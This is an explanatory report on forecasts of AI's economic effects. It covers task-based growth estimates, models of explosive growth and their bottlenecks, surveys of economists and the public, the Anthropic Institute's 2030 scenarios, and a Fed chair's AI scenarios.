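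There is a good case for some secrecy, because publishing the details of how AI speeds up research could help every other developer do the same, which would leave everyone less time to prepare. But a government could learn the rate of progress without learning the methods behind it. METR's assessment shows this can work, since the main conclusion reached the public within a week of the investigation's end, even though most of the best evidence did not.

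People were surprised partly because of secrecy and partly because they hadn't believed public warnings. Anthropic had published a graph of how much AI was automating its research. Extending the trend puts the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher in late 2027, close to several of the AI Futures Project's other estimates. Mowshowitz argues that company staff had been warning about this for months and that outsiders should have believed them sooner. But outsiders had some reason for doubt, because the companies profit from excitement about AI and the public couldn't see most of the data behind the warnings.

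For the charity with two projects, the chance of public notice, p, is an average over the paths, weighted by how likely each one is. Suppose the public would have useful notice 10% of the time under self-acceleration and 50% of the time otherwise. If the charity thinks self-acceleration has a 30% chance, p is 0.38, just high enough to favour the slow project. If it raises that estimate to 40%, p falls to 0.34 and the urgent project is the better choice, even before allowing for the earlier date that self-acceleration implies.

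## Could human-level AI make growth explosive, or would bottlenecks hold it back?

AI could improve very quickly without the economy growing very quickly. Estimates of its effect range from less than a tenth of a percentage point of extra growth a year to explosive growth, in which the world economy grows by 30% a year or more. Most of these estimates come from task-based models, which treat production as a large number of tasks that either people or machines can do. The results differ mainly because economists disagree about how many tasks AI will take over, how soon, and how much the remaining tasks will limit growth.

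### A low estimate and its assumptions

The best-known low estimate comes from a Nobel prize-winning economist at MIT. Daron Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, multiplied two numbers:

productivity gain = share of tasks affected × average cost saving on those tasks

4.6% × 14.4% = about 0.7%

This is the gain in total factor productivity (TFP) over the full ten years. Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), a blog post about an earlier draft, puts this at only about 0.07% a year. The formula is a version of Hulten's theorem, which holds that when part of the economy becomes slightly more efficient, total productivity rises by the cost saving times that part's share of the economy.

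The estimate depends on several assumptions:

- AI affects 4.6% of tasks within ten years. Acemoglu started with research suggesting that AI could do or help with about 20% of tasks, weighted by their value, and assumed that firms would find it profitable for about 23% of those.
- AI cuts labour costs on those tasks by 27%. This figure comes from trials of early AI tools in writing and customer service.
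- Labour makes up a little over half of the cost of each task, so the overall saving is 14.4%.
- AI doesn't greatly speed up science or lead to important new products.

Acemoglu also expected AI to save less on hard tasks, where success depends on context and is difficult to measure. Allowing for this brought his estimate of the gain below 0.55%.

The first two assumptions now look too low. Todd's figure of 5.7% of work tasks by the end of 2025 is more than Acemoglu assumed for a whole decade, although the two measures aren't exactly comparable. AI that can finish a day's software work probably saves more than an early chatbot did on a memo. Nobody has measured the average saving from 2026 systems across the economy, so the larger figures in this table are illustrative.

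| Inputs | Share of tasks | Average cost saving | TFP gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu's estimate | 4.6% | 14.4% | 0.7% |
| Tasks AI was assisting with by the end of 2025 | 5.7% | 14.4% | 0.8% |
| All the tasks early research thought AI could affect | 20% | 14.4% | 2.9% |
| The same tasks, with labour costs cut by half | 20% | 27% | 5.4% |
| Half of all tasks, with labour costs cut by half | 50% | 27% | 13.5% |

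The last row adds about 1.3% a year, which would roughly double the usual pace of American productivity growth. Other economists have also reached higher figures than Acemoglu. Jones and Tonetti (2026) report in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* that Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of the data and calculated a gain of 0.7 percentage points a year. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) wrote three scenarios for the Anthropic Institute, part of the AI developer Anthropic. In the lowest, GDP is 1.6% higher by 2030 than it would be without AI.

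None of these inputs produces explosive growth, and the formula isn't designed to show it. The formula holds only for small changes and doesn't include any way for this year's extra output to speed up next year's growth.

### How growth could feed on itself

The argument for explosive growth has three steps.

**Machines replace labour.** Today's output depends on both machines and workers. A common approximation is:

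output = A × K^0.4 × L^0.6

Here K is capital, such as machines and buildings, L is labour, and A is TFP. Doubling capital without adding workers raises output by only 32%, because each worker can only use so many machines. If machines could do all the work, the formula would become output = A × K, and doubling capital would double output.

**Output buys more machines.** Each year the economy invests some of its output in new capital, while some of the old capital wears out:

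change in K = (share of output invested × output) − (share of K that wears out × K)

If output equals A × K, where K is the stock of machines and A is the output per machine, the growth rate is the share of output invested times A, minus the share of machines that wears out. This rate doesn't fall as machines accumulate. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) reviewed models of this kind and concluded that automating production alone would raise growth dramatically, because machines could then make more machines.

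Full automation doesn't guarantee explosive growth, because growth also depends on how much machines produce for their cost. Jones and Tonetti start with an economy that invests 20% of its output, loses 5% of its capital a year and produces $0.40 a year per dollar of capital. It grows at 3% a year (0.20 × 0.4 − 0.05). If full automation left output per dollar of capital unchanged, growth would still be 3%. To reach 30%, the economy could invest 35% of its output in machines that each produce their own cost in a year (0.35 × 1 − 0.05). That seems plausible for AI doing office work on computer chips, but much less certain for robots. *Forecasts of AI growth extended* (Cunningham, 2025) lists a model by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh in which reaching full automation within 20 years brings growth of about 18% a year.

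**Automated research raises productivity further.** The first two steps can make growth fast, but steady. For growth to keep accelerating, the machines themselves have to get better. Jones and Tonetti use this equation:

yearly growth in ideas = c × R / Q³

R is the amount spent on research, Q is the stock of ideas and c is a constant. The cube reflects evidence that ideas get harder to find. Once the stock of ideas has doubled, it takes eight times as much research to keep it growing at the same rate. Full automation helps because research no longer depends on a limited number of scientists and can grow as fast as the economy that pays for it.

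The condition for acceleration has two parts. Let *a* be the percentage by which 1% more research eventually raises the stock of ideas. Let *b* be the percentage by which 1% more ideas raises output, including the output from the extra machines it pays for. Growth keeps accelerating if:

a × b > 1

A 1% increase in output then pays for research that eventually raises output by more than another 1%, and so on. With the cube in the equation, *a* is one third, so *b* has to be more than 3 for *ab* to exceed 1. Jones and Tonetti's figures imply that *b* is about 2.9 (making *ab* 0.95) if AI continues the pattern of automation in American business since 1950, and about 6.2 (making *ab* 2.06) if machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry.

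If the product is below one, growth eventually settles at a steady rate. With the population growing at 1% a year, that rate would be 19% if the product were 0.95, but only 3% if it were 0.75. The threshold of one applies while people still do a shrinking share of the tasks. If machines come to do every task, growth in this model accelerates without limit even when the product is below one. A real economy can't reach infinite output, so an "explosion" in the model means growth becomes extremely fast until something the model leaves out stops it.

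### What happens if some tasks still need people?

The main argument against explosive growth is that the tasks machines can't do will limit the value of everything they can do. Jones and Tonetti call these tasks weak links. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones 2026) gives the example of matrix calculations, which computers can do very fast, though people still have to decide which calculation to do.

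The strength of this effect depends on the elasticity of substitution, a number that shows how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. Below one, every task is essential, so unlimited amounts of some tasks still give a limited total. The arithmetic is easiest when the elasticity is 0.5. If all tasks start out equally important and the economy does one unit of each, then:

1 / output = the average, over all tasks, of 1 / (amount of that task)

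Output starts at 1. Suppose AI can then do half the tasks in unlimited quantity, so those tasks contribute zero to the average. If the workers who did them can't do anything else, the other tasks still contribute 1 each, so the average falls to 0.5 and output doubles. If those workers all move to the remaining tasks, twice as many people do each one, so each contributes 0.5. The average then falls to 0.25 and output quadruples.

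With 90% of tasks free, output rises tenfold if workers stay out of the remaining tasks, and a hundredfold if they move. The result also changes a lot with the elasticity:

| Elasticity | Half of tasks free: workers can't move | Half free: workers move | 90% free: workers can't move | 90% free: workers move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 (Jones and Tonetti) | 1.3 times | 2.7 times | 2.7 times | 27 times |
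| 0.5 | 2 times | 4 times | 10 times | 100 times |
| 0.61 (Epoch AI's default) | 2.9 times | 5.8 times | 35 times | 345 times |

Jones and Tonetti apply the version without movement to parts of today's economy. Software accounts for about 2% of American GDP, so with an elasticity of 0.5, unlimited free software would raise GDP by about 2%. They put cognitive work at a third of GDP. If AI did all of it, GDP would rise by less than 20% with an elasticity of 0.3, rise by 50% with an elasticity of 0.5, and more than triple with an elasticity of 0.75.

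Most of the gains come from the last tasks. Suppose AI takes over another 5% of all tasks each year, the elasticity is 0.5 and workers can't move. Growth from automation would be about 5% in the first year, 11% in the year the automated share rose from 50% to 55%, 33% when it rose from 80% to 85%, and 100% when it rose from 90% to 95%. Because growth would surge near the end even though AI progressed steadily, governments that waited for growth figures to show how far automation had gone would get little notice.

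A few tasks that always need people would set a ceiling on output, but this would limit how long explosive growth could last more than whether it could happen. If 5% of tasks could never be automated, output could still rise 20-fold at an elasticity of 0.5, even if nobody changed jobs. That is enough for more than eleven years of growth at 30% a year. At an elasticity of 0.3, the ceiling would be 3.6 times today's output, or about five years of such growth. After that, growth would fall to the rate at which people got better at the remaining tasks, which Jones and Tonetti put at 0.5% a year.

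The evidence on the elasticity is thin. Korinek and colleagues use 0.5, which goes back to an estimate for three broad groups of occupations, and they note that other estimates are above one. If the elasticity were one or more, no task would be essential and this argument would fail. Jones and Tonetti chose 0.3 based on how easily capital replaces labour in the economy as a whole, but that may be a poor guide to how well one task can replace another when AI does both.

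Weak links also affect risks differently from growth. The economy has to automate most of its tasks before growth takes off, but an attacker could do serious harm with AI that is good at only a few. Jones points out that damaging one link can be enough, for instance by using AI to hack the financial system.

### Why similar models disagree

An influential 2019 paper by Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones found that both explosive growth and bottlenecks were possible. According to Jones and Tonetti, growth in that paper's model can explode if AI fully automates both production and research, but bottlenecks can hold it back if AI doesn't. The model takes the pace of automation as an input, while later models try to derive it.

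One of these is Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), which links AI development to the whole economy. Investment buys chips and research, which allow developers to train AI that can do more tasks. The chips also run "digital workers", each equivalent to one person doing a task. These workers raise output, some of which is reinvested in AI. GATE holds total factor productivity constant outside AI, so growth comes only from replacing labour and building more capital.

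Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* finds that, in its model's default run, growth can exceed 20% a year once AI has automated 30% of tasks, and 30% a year once it has automated 50–70%. These results depend heavily on the run's assumption that workers move instantly to the remaining tasks. If 30% of tasks became free and all workers moved to the rest, an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.61 would multiply the effective amount of labour by about 2.5. With labour earning 60% of income, output would rise by about 70% before any extra investment. Spread over three years, that is growth of roughly 20% a year. If automation took 20 years to reach 30% of tasks, the same gain would add less than 3% a year.

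GATE has some flaws that may make its projected growth too fast and others that may make it too slow. Epoch AI's *Announcing GATE* acknowledges that the model lets AI replace all human labour without needing robots, and that it immediately puts 20% of world output into AI investment. In the model, a planner with perfect foresight chooses that level of investment, while real investors face uncertainty and can't capture all the benefits of research. Golub, an economist who reviewed the model for Epoch AI, called its assumptions about the cost of expanding quickly controversial, but found it valuable to have something definite to argue about. The model also leaves out progress in other technologies, which probably makes growth too slow in the long run.

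The default run's dates are also badly wrong. Empiricrafting's *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, a podcast by economists, highlights the run's projection that the world economy will grow by 23% in 2027. That year is less than a month away, and world output is still close to its old trend. GATE's link between automation and growth could still be roughly right, but its default dates are too unreliable to use for planning.

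To study past automation, Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's research tool to list essential tasks in several American industries and estimate how much of each task machines were doing at different dates. Combining this with economic data, they concluded that machines had improved at their tasks at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people had at theirs. If American businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, at least 87% of their TFP growth up to 2023 would not have happened. Most of the benefit came from moving tasks from people to machines, which improve faster.

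They then projected two scenarios. If AI continues the general pattern, growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13% above its old trend. If machines everywhere improve as they have in computing, growth reaches nearly 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some tasks always need people.

The paper is preliminary, and its results depend on a "heroic measurement", as Jones and Tonetti call it, that uses ChatGPT's estimates of the speed of automation. If those estimates were twice the true figure, the yearly gap between machines and people in American business would shrink from 3.6 percentage points to 0.1. The projections have also changed between versions. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, quotes a projection in which output is 4% higher by 2040 and an explosion might be detectable only after 2100.

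A more basic problem is that both projections rely on the speed of past machines. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) discusses a fastest scenario of 13% growth by 2040, and argues that the figure should be at least 30% because automation will probably come sooner. AI's progress in software and mathematics during 2026 supports that criticism for cognitive tasks. It is much weaker evidence about nursing or electrical repairs, the sort of tasks that could become the weak links.

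*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models two feedback loops. In the first, progress in one research field helps others. Better software can speed up research on chips, for example, and better chips can speed up research on software. In the second, higher output pays for more research in every field. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding ideas. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, automating all software research and 5% of work in other sectors leads to infinite growth within six years. Bottlenecks don't prevent this as long as AI takes over tasks fast enough.

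The six years start once software research is fully automated, which hasn't happened yet, even at Anthropic. The result also depends on the research loop continuing to outpace diminishing returns far beyond the levels researchers have observed.

| Model | Assumptions that produce the result | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Aghion, Jones and Jones | AI automates all of production and research, or leaves some tasks to people | Growth can explode in the first case; bottlenecks can limit it in the second |
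| Trammell and Korinek | Machines do all production, including making more machines | Much faster growth, even without automated research |
| *GATE* | Workers move freely, investment surges and TFP is constant | Over 20% growth with 30% of tasks automated |
| Jones and Tonetti | Tasks are hard to substitute, and machines improve at past rates | 2.5% growth by 2075, or an explosion before 2060 at computer-industry speed |
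| Davidson and colleagues | AI automates all software research, and research fields help one another | An explosion within six years of that point |

Korinek co-wrote two of these five models, Charles Jones co-wrote two others, and they worked together on the Anthropic Institute's scenarios. The models therefore don't come from separate schools of thought. Economists who know each other's work well can get anything from a slight acceleration in growth to an explosion by changing a few assumptions. The speed at which AI takes over tasks seems to matter most, and economic data from before AI provide little evidence about it.

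### What could keep growth below 30%?

Physical experiments may slow research even if AI produces excellent ideas. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* lists real-world experiments and a shortage of data among the obstacles to automating science. Suppose experiments make up half of research and AI can't speed them up, but it can do an unlimited amount of the other half. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 between the two halves, research output would double. By the ideas equation, that would eventually raise the stock of ideas by only 26%. Korinek and colleagues also expect physical tasks to slow research. Even in their extreme scenario, faster discovery raises labour productivity by well under 1% by 2030, though they think this is probably a lower bound because they leave out some feedback.

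The usual reply is that AI research needs computers more than laboratories, and that a richer economy could run many more experiments at once. AI might also choose better experiments or replace some with simulations. But running more experiments at once would help less when a single experiment has to take years. Even a thousand laboratories can't find out in one year whether a drug is safe to take for ten. Physical experiments therefore seem likely to delay explosive growth, unless software progress alone produces AI that can build and run laboratories cheaply.

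Energy supply and chip production would also take time to expand. GATE accounts for the heat that computing produces and for higher costs when computing grows quickly, but it doesn't model electricity supply or chip factories in detail. People who expect explosive growth reply that power stations and factories are products too, so an automated economy could build them faster. Automation would help less early on, when people still have to do much of the building.

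The ultimate physical limits are further away. The world uses energy at a rate of about 20 terawatts, while the Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight. If energy use grew in line with output, a decade of 30% annual growth would multiply it by 14, to 280 terawatts. After 26 years it would reach about 20,000 terawatts, and the waste heat would be catastrophic. Greater efficiency or activity in space could extend the growth, but energy would still limit how long it could last, even with no shortage of workers.

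Regulation could reserve some tasks for people for as long as voters wanted. GATE leaves this out, and *On Not Feeling the AGI* criticises Epoch AI for ignoring the legal and social obstacles that matter most if AI does not take off. If the law reserved 10% of tasks for people, the elasticity example would cap the rise in output at between ten and a hundred times. Growth could still be explosive for a while, but rules can also slow automation long before it reaches 90% of tasks. For example, a government might require years of testing before AI could treat patients.

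Competition between countries would put pressure on governments to relax such rules, because a country growing ten percentage points faster than a rival would double its relative size in about seven years. But many countries have kept strict planning and medical rules despite their costs, and people who fear losing their jobs could demand stricter ones. Regulation seems more likely to make growth uneven between countries than to stop it everywhere.

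Human demand could limit growth even if AI keeps improving. When some products become very cheap, people often spend a larger share of their money on things that haven't, such as live performances or care from another person. Economists call this the Baumol effect. Suppose 80% of spending goes on products whose output grows by 40% a year, and 20% on human services that don't grow at all. Total growth is then about 32%. If people have so much of the cheap products that human services rise to 80% of spending, growth falls to about 8%, even though AI is improving as fast as before.

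Something like this has already happened in computing. Computers have improved enormously since 1985, but information technology has stayed at roughly 3% to 4.5% of American output because its prices fell so quickly. A reader commenting on *On Not Feeling the AGI* called the Baumol effect by far the most convincing argument against explosive growth. GATE excludes the effect by treating everything people consume as a single product.

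One reply to the demand objection is that human-level AI could provide most services as well as people do, so only services where customers insist on a human would stay scarce. Nobody knows how large that group of services would be. A second reply is that growth doesn't have to come from consumption. Owners of AI companies could keep reinvesting in machines, laboratories or weapons, all of which count towards GDP. The objection is therefore stronger against growth in what ordinary people consume than against growth in total output.

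The world economy has never grown at anything close to 30% a year. China grew about 10% a year for three decades, when it could copy technology from richer countries. American income per person has grown around 2% a year for about 150 years, even as electricity, cars and computers arrived. Anyone predicting that AI will make growth explosive needs evidence strong enough to outweigh that record.

People who expect an explosion point to a longer record, in which world output took more than a thousand years to double in early farming societies, about 150 years in the seventeenth century and as little as 15 in the twentieth. They explain the acceleration with a loop like the one for AI. More people had more ideas, those ideas produced more food, and more food allowed the population to grow. The loop broke when richer families began having fewer children, and AI workers could restore it because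 an economy can build as many as it can afford. The data for early periods are very rough, but the explanation fits the equations above. The growth rate has also risen roughly tenfold since the seventeenth century, the same increase as going from 3% to 30%. But that rise took about three centuries, so it is not an example of growth increasing that much within a single working life.

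## What growth and employment do forecasters expect by 2030 and 2050?

Economic models of human-level AI produce very different growth rates, but most economists asked for a forecast choose a rate close to today's, even for a future in which machines outperform people at most work. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) collected forecasts for the United States from 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026.

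The researchers invited 4,866 experts, but only about 3% completed the survey, which took eight hours on average. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the results, calls the 69 economists "leading", but only two came from the researchers' list of well-known economists, such as Nobel prize-winners. Most of the others work on AI, growth or technological change.

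Respondents considered three scenarios for what AI will be able to do by the end of 2030:

- **Slow:** AI is a capable assistant. It writes literature reviews as well as a good doctoral student and can do half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day.
- **Moderate:** AI can do almost all freelance software jobs that take five days. Automated laboratories make rapid advances in solar cells, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can.
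- **Rapid:** AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. It cuts years of research to months or days, outperforms every freelance programmer and paralegal, and controls robots that can help in any home or factory.

AI counted as having an ability only if it was as cheap and reliable as people, so the rapid scenario comes close to human-level AI that costs no more than human labor. The scenarios describe what AI can do, and respondents had to judge how much firms would use it. On average, the economists gave the slow scenario a 39% chance, the moderate one 47% and the rapid one 14%. Superforecasters gave the rapid scenario a 13% chance, and the public gave it 18%.

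The table shows the median economist's forecasts, first without assuming any scenario and then assuming rapid progress. Brackets show 80% ranges, meaning that the typical economist saw a 10% chance of a result below the range and a 10% chance of one above it.

| Measure | Recent level | 2030 | 2030 if rapid | 2050 | 2050 if rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth per year | 2.4% | 2.5% | 3.3% (1.2–5.5%) | 2.5% | 3.5% (1.0–7.0%) |
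| TFP growth per year | 1.0% | 1.2% | 2.0% | 1.5% | 2.5% |
| Labour force participation | 62.6% | 61.0% | 59.3% | 58.3% | 55.0% (45.5–61%) |
| Wealth held by the richest tenth of households | 71.2% | 73.2% | 75.0% | 75.0% | 80.0% |

Growth of 2.5% is slightly more optimistic than most government and private forecasts for the next few years, which are close to 2%. The 2050 forecasts under rapid progress would be large changes, but each has a precedent. American growth last averaged more than 3.5% over a decade in 1992–2001, labor force participation was last below 60% in the 1960s, and the richest tenth last held 80% of wealth in 1939. No group's median forecast was close to 30% growth. The AI experts had the highest forecast for 2050 under rapid progress, at 5.3%.

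The economists expected unemployment of only 6% in 2050 under rapid progress, compared with 5% otherwise. They expected the loss of work to appear mainly as a fall in labour force participation. Karger and colleagues estimated how much of that fall AI would cause by comparing the rapid scenario with the slow one. Participation falls by 7 points from its early 2026 level in the rapid scenario and by 2.8 points in the slow one, where the fall is mostly due to an ageing population. The 4.2-point difference, applied to 270 million people aged 16 and over, is about 11 million people, which they rounded to 10 million. The estimate is rough because AI would probably cause some job losses in the slow scenario too.

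The economists are also more worried than their median forecasts suggest. Karger and colleagues combined the individual forecasts for 2050 under rapid AI progress and found about a one-in-seven chance that labor force participation would fall below 45%, which would mean tens of millions of people leaving the workforce.

### Why they expect striking machines and modest growth

It is tempting to blame the low growth forecast on the low probability of rapid progress, but the arithmetic doesn't support this. The economists' median growth forecasts for 2030 were 2.0% under slow progress, 2.6% under moderate and 3.3% under rapid. Weighting them by the average probabilities gives:

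0.39 × 2.0 + 0.47 × 2.6 + 0.14 × 3.3 = about 2.5%

Even if the slow scenario were impossible and the other two equally likely, expected growth would be just under 3%. The economists expect modest growth because they think even extraordinary AI would add only about a percentage point to growth.

In their written explanations, the economists most often cited slow diffusion. Electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity, and the economists expected AI to spread unevenly too. Under rapid progress, they thought generative AI would assist with only 24% of working hours in 2030. They also mentioned shortages of power and chips, the years it takes to build data centres, an ageing population, lower immigration and trade wars. Some added that rapid AI could itself reduce output, through social unrest or because huge numbers of people stopped working.

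Slow diffusion is a good reason to expect little extra growth by 2030, but a weaker one for 2050, when firms would have had 20 years to adopt machines that outperform people. The economists themselves expected AI to assist with 62% of working hours by then. Tasks that machines can't do might still hold back the economy, but the rapid scenario includes capable robots, which leaves few such tasks. A forecast of 3.5% therefore seems plausible only with strict regulation, a strong preference for human services or severe problems elsewhere.

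Some respondents may not have fully accepted the scenario. Those who departed from it usually assumed that robots would improve more slowly than software. The survey displayed historical data prominently next to the questions, and Karger and colleagues acknowledge that this may have kept forecasts too close to the past. But forecasts that AI would soon eliminate jobs have a poor record, and the economists may have been cautious for that reason.

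### Do they disagree about AI or about the economy?

Economists could disagree about future growth because they expect different progress in AI or because they expect different effects from the same progress. Cunningham had concluded that the argument is mostly about AI. Karger and colleagues tested this by dividing the variation in the economists' 2030 growth forecasts into four parts:

- 79% came from individual economists' uncertainty about growth within a given scenario.
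- 16% came from disagreement between economists about growth within a given scenario.
- 5% came from individual economists' uncertainty about which scenario would happen.
- 0.3% came from disagreement between economists about which scenario would happen.

Disagreement about economic effects was about 50 times as important as disagreement about AI progress. It mattered even more for labor force participation in 2050, where it accounted for 40% of the variation.

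The economists do disagree about how likely rapid AI progress is. A quarter of them gave it a chance of 6.7% or less, and another quarter gave it at least 20%. These differences barely affect their growth forecasts because most of them think the scenarios would produce similar growth. The same disagreement would affect forecasts far more among people who expected rapid progress to bring 30% growth. The three scenarios are also broad, so two economists could both picture "rapid" progress but have very different machines in mind. Cunningham may still be right about the wider debate, which includes people with far more extreme expectations of AI than the economists in this sample.

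The economists answered before AI's breakthroughs in mathematics and METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed. In software, AI has already roughly reached the level of the slow scenario, four years early. A 14% chance of rapid progress therefore looks low, although the robots in the rapid scenario could still take much longer. Raising that probability may not change the growth forecast much. Another panel, surveyed in February 2026, thought rapid progress more likely than these economists did but made almost the same economic forecasts.

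### The Anthropic Institute's three scenarios

In September 2026, Korinek and colleagues instead built a model of the American economy and used it to calculate what three sets of assumptions about AI would each mean by January 2030. They attached no probabilities to the results. The institute's owner, Anthropic, has a commercial interest in how people see AI's effects, and the model's estimate of current AI use relies partly on data from Claude. The paper presents its views as the researchers' own, and at least 18 outside economists, including Acemoglu, commented on an early draft.

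The model divides jobs into knowledge work, which covers 62% of workers, and everything else. AI affects only the first group. The calculation has four main steps, shown here for the middle scenario:

1. AI is able to affect 30% of the economy's tasks, and people use it 40% of the time on those tasks. It therefore performs 0.3 × 0.4 = 12% of all tasks, counting both those it automates and those where it assists a worker.
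2. AI makes each of those tasks 57% more productive, which is 0.45 in logarithms. Labour earns 60% of income, so TFP rises by about 0.12 × 0.45 × 0.6 = 3.2%.
3. Automation makes machines more profitable, which attracts investment. The capital stock ends up 14% larger than it would be without AI, and GDP 8.3% higher.
4. Firms need fewer knowledge workers, some of whom have to find jobs in other occupations. Unemployment rises because moving is slow and because knowledge workers' pay doesn't fall quickly enough for firms to keep everyone.

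The scenarios also differ in how often AI replaces workers instead of assisting them, how many new tasks appear for people, and how hard it is to change occupations.

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Assumptions for 2030** | | | |
| Tasks AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| How often people use it on those tasks | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain on each task | 35% | 57% | 123% |
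| AI use that replaces a worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks per 100 automated | 50 | 25 | 0 |
| **Results in January 2030** | | | |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth over the previous year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Unemployment, knowledge workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |

In the model without AI, growth is 2%, overall unemployment is 3.8% and unemployment among knowledge workers is 2.9%. The modest scenario would therefore be hard to notice, and the substantial one would feel like a strong boom with some painful career changes. Unemployment in the extreme scenario would be higher than in the worst year after the 2008 financial crisis, even though the economy would be growing faster than ever.

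The unemployment figures depend heavily on how quickly pay adjusts. If knowledge workers' pay fell at once to whatever level kept them employed, overall unemployment in the extreme scenario would be only 3.1%, but their pay would be 42% lower than without AI. If pay hardly adjusted, unemployment would reach 15.2%. Korinek and colleagues chose a value between these two extremes and say there is no agreed figure.

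The model leaves out several things that could make the outcome better or worse. It doesn't include rapid progress in robotics, which is largely why it stops at 2030. It also leaves out financial crises, policy responses such as emergency benefits, and the further job losses that occur in an ordinary recession when unemployed people cut their spending. Faster research doesn't improve AI itself in the model, so the model can't produce the explosive growth that some of the same economists have studied elsewhere.

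Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, an interactive version of the model, lists reviewers' unresolved criticisms. Some thought the extreme scenario was better read as a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one understated effects already visible. Some doubted that jobs exposed to AI would decline at all. If AI made legal advice much cheaper, for example, people might buy so much more of it that firms needed as many lawyers as before.

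### What American adults expect

In August 2026 the same team surveyed 10,980 American adults about when AI would be able to do eight tasks as well as a skilled professional, how much people would use it, how much time it would save, whether it would work alone, and how long displaced workers would take to find a new occupation. The team didn't ask for economic forecasts, but used the model to calculate an economic outcome from each person's answers.

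Respondents' opinions differed widely. About 52% expected AI to be able to run a small online business with no employees by 2030. While 39% expected it to make a Nobel-level discovery by then, 40% said it never would. About 30% thought AI would save no time even on a task suited to it, and 49% thought it would at least halve the time. The median outcome was close to the substantial scenario, with GDP 8.6% higher than without AI and unemployment of 4.6%. The middle half of the GDP results ranged from 3% to 19%.

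These outcomes include only the 3,259 people (30% of the sample) who answered all five questions. People who felt able to answer may have had more experience with AI than the rest.

The result also conflicts with the public's direct forecasts. Members of the public in Karger and colleagues' survey expected growth to average 2.4% a year over 2025–29, which is hard to reconcile with the 5.3% growth in 2029 in the median outcome from the Anthropic Institute's survey. People may not work out what their beliefs about AI imply for the economy, or the model may turn those beliefs into unrealistically high growth. We can't tell from the two surveys which explanation is right, so it would be a mistake to say that the public *expects* AI to raise GDP by 8.6%.

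### A boom that turns into a bust

US Federal Reserve chair Kevin Warsh described three scenarios for AI in San Francisco on 16 November 2026. He gave no figures or probabilities and called the scenarios illustrations rather than forecasts, according to Inquisitr's *Fed Chair Kevin Warsh maps 3 AI scenarios, including job losses* (2026). In the first, AI raises productivity, workers and owners both benefit, and growth stays above its long-run average with nearly full employment. In the second, growth is also high, but automation and the difficulty of changing jobs push unemployment up. In the third, investors spend heavily on AI but the returns disappoint, so share prices fall, the economy slows and unemployment rises more noticeably (Rugaber, *Fed Chairman Warsh grapples with AI’s potential economic impact*, 2026).

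The first two resemble milder and harsher versions of the Anthropic Institute's scenarios. The third has no equivalent there because the model leaves out financial markets. This third case resembles the stall after heavy investment that could slow AI progress, but share prices could also collapse while AI kept improving. Many railway companies went bankrupt in the nineteenth century even though railways were very useful.

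Warsh's speech doesn't provide independent support for the Anthropic Institute's model. One of the three leaders of the Fed task force behind the conference is Charles Jones, who co-wrote the model and is at Anthropic while on leave from Stanford, according to the Federal Reserve's *Productivity and Jobs* (2026). The others are technology investor Marc Andreessen and Microsoft executive Asha Sharma. Central banks plan for bad outcomes whether or not they think them likely. Pringle (2026), in *Kevin Warsh has Fed staff building Wall Street-style contingencies for AI outcomes*, reports that Fed staff are preparing for possibilities ranging from a growth boom to attacks on critical infrastructure.

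Macroeconomists take the third scenario seriously. The FT-Booth survey, run by the *Financial Times* and the University of Chicago's business school, published results on 30 November. Respondents expected growth to continue, and their most common answer for when the next recession would start was 2029 or later. If a recession came, they thought a collapse in AI spending would be the most likely cause, according to Econbrowser's *FT-Booth Survey* (2026).

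Menzie Chinn, the economist who wrote the Econbrowser post, pointed out that a fall in AI spending would be hard to separate from a stock market crash, because technology companies make up a third to a half of the value of the main American share index. The largest data-centre companies plan to invest $500 billion more than in 2026. If that investment stopped, construction workers and electricians would lose work as well as software engineers.

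### Comparing forecasts with scenarios

Economists in Karger and colleagues' survey made conditional forecasts, such as 3.3% growth if AI progress is rapid. These numbers are what they expect under that condition, and anyone planning a budget can weight them by the chance that the condition comes true. But if progress turns out to be moderate, nobody will find out whether the rapid forecast was right. A scenario, by contrast, describes a possible outcome without giving its likelihood. A finance ministry can use one to test whether its unemployment fund would survive a bad case, but not to decide how much to spend on preparing for that case.

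Comparing the two sources' growth rates directly can also be misleading, because the extreme scenario's 15.4% is for a single year, while the economists forecast an average for 2025–29. Calculating the same average from the model's GDP figures gives a fairer comparison.

| Forecast or scenario | Average growth per year, 2025–29 |
|---|---|
| Modest scenario | 2.3% |
| Economists, no scenario assumed | 2.5% |
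| Economists, assuming rapid progress | 3.3% |
| AI experts, assuming rapid progress | 3.7% |
| Substantial scenario | 3.7% |
| Extreme scenario | 7.9% |

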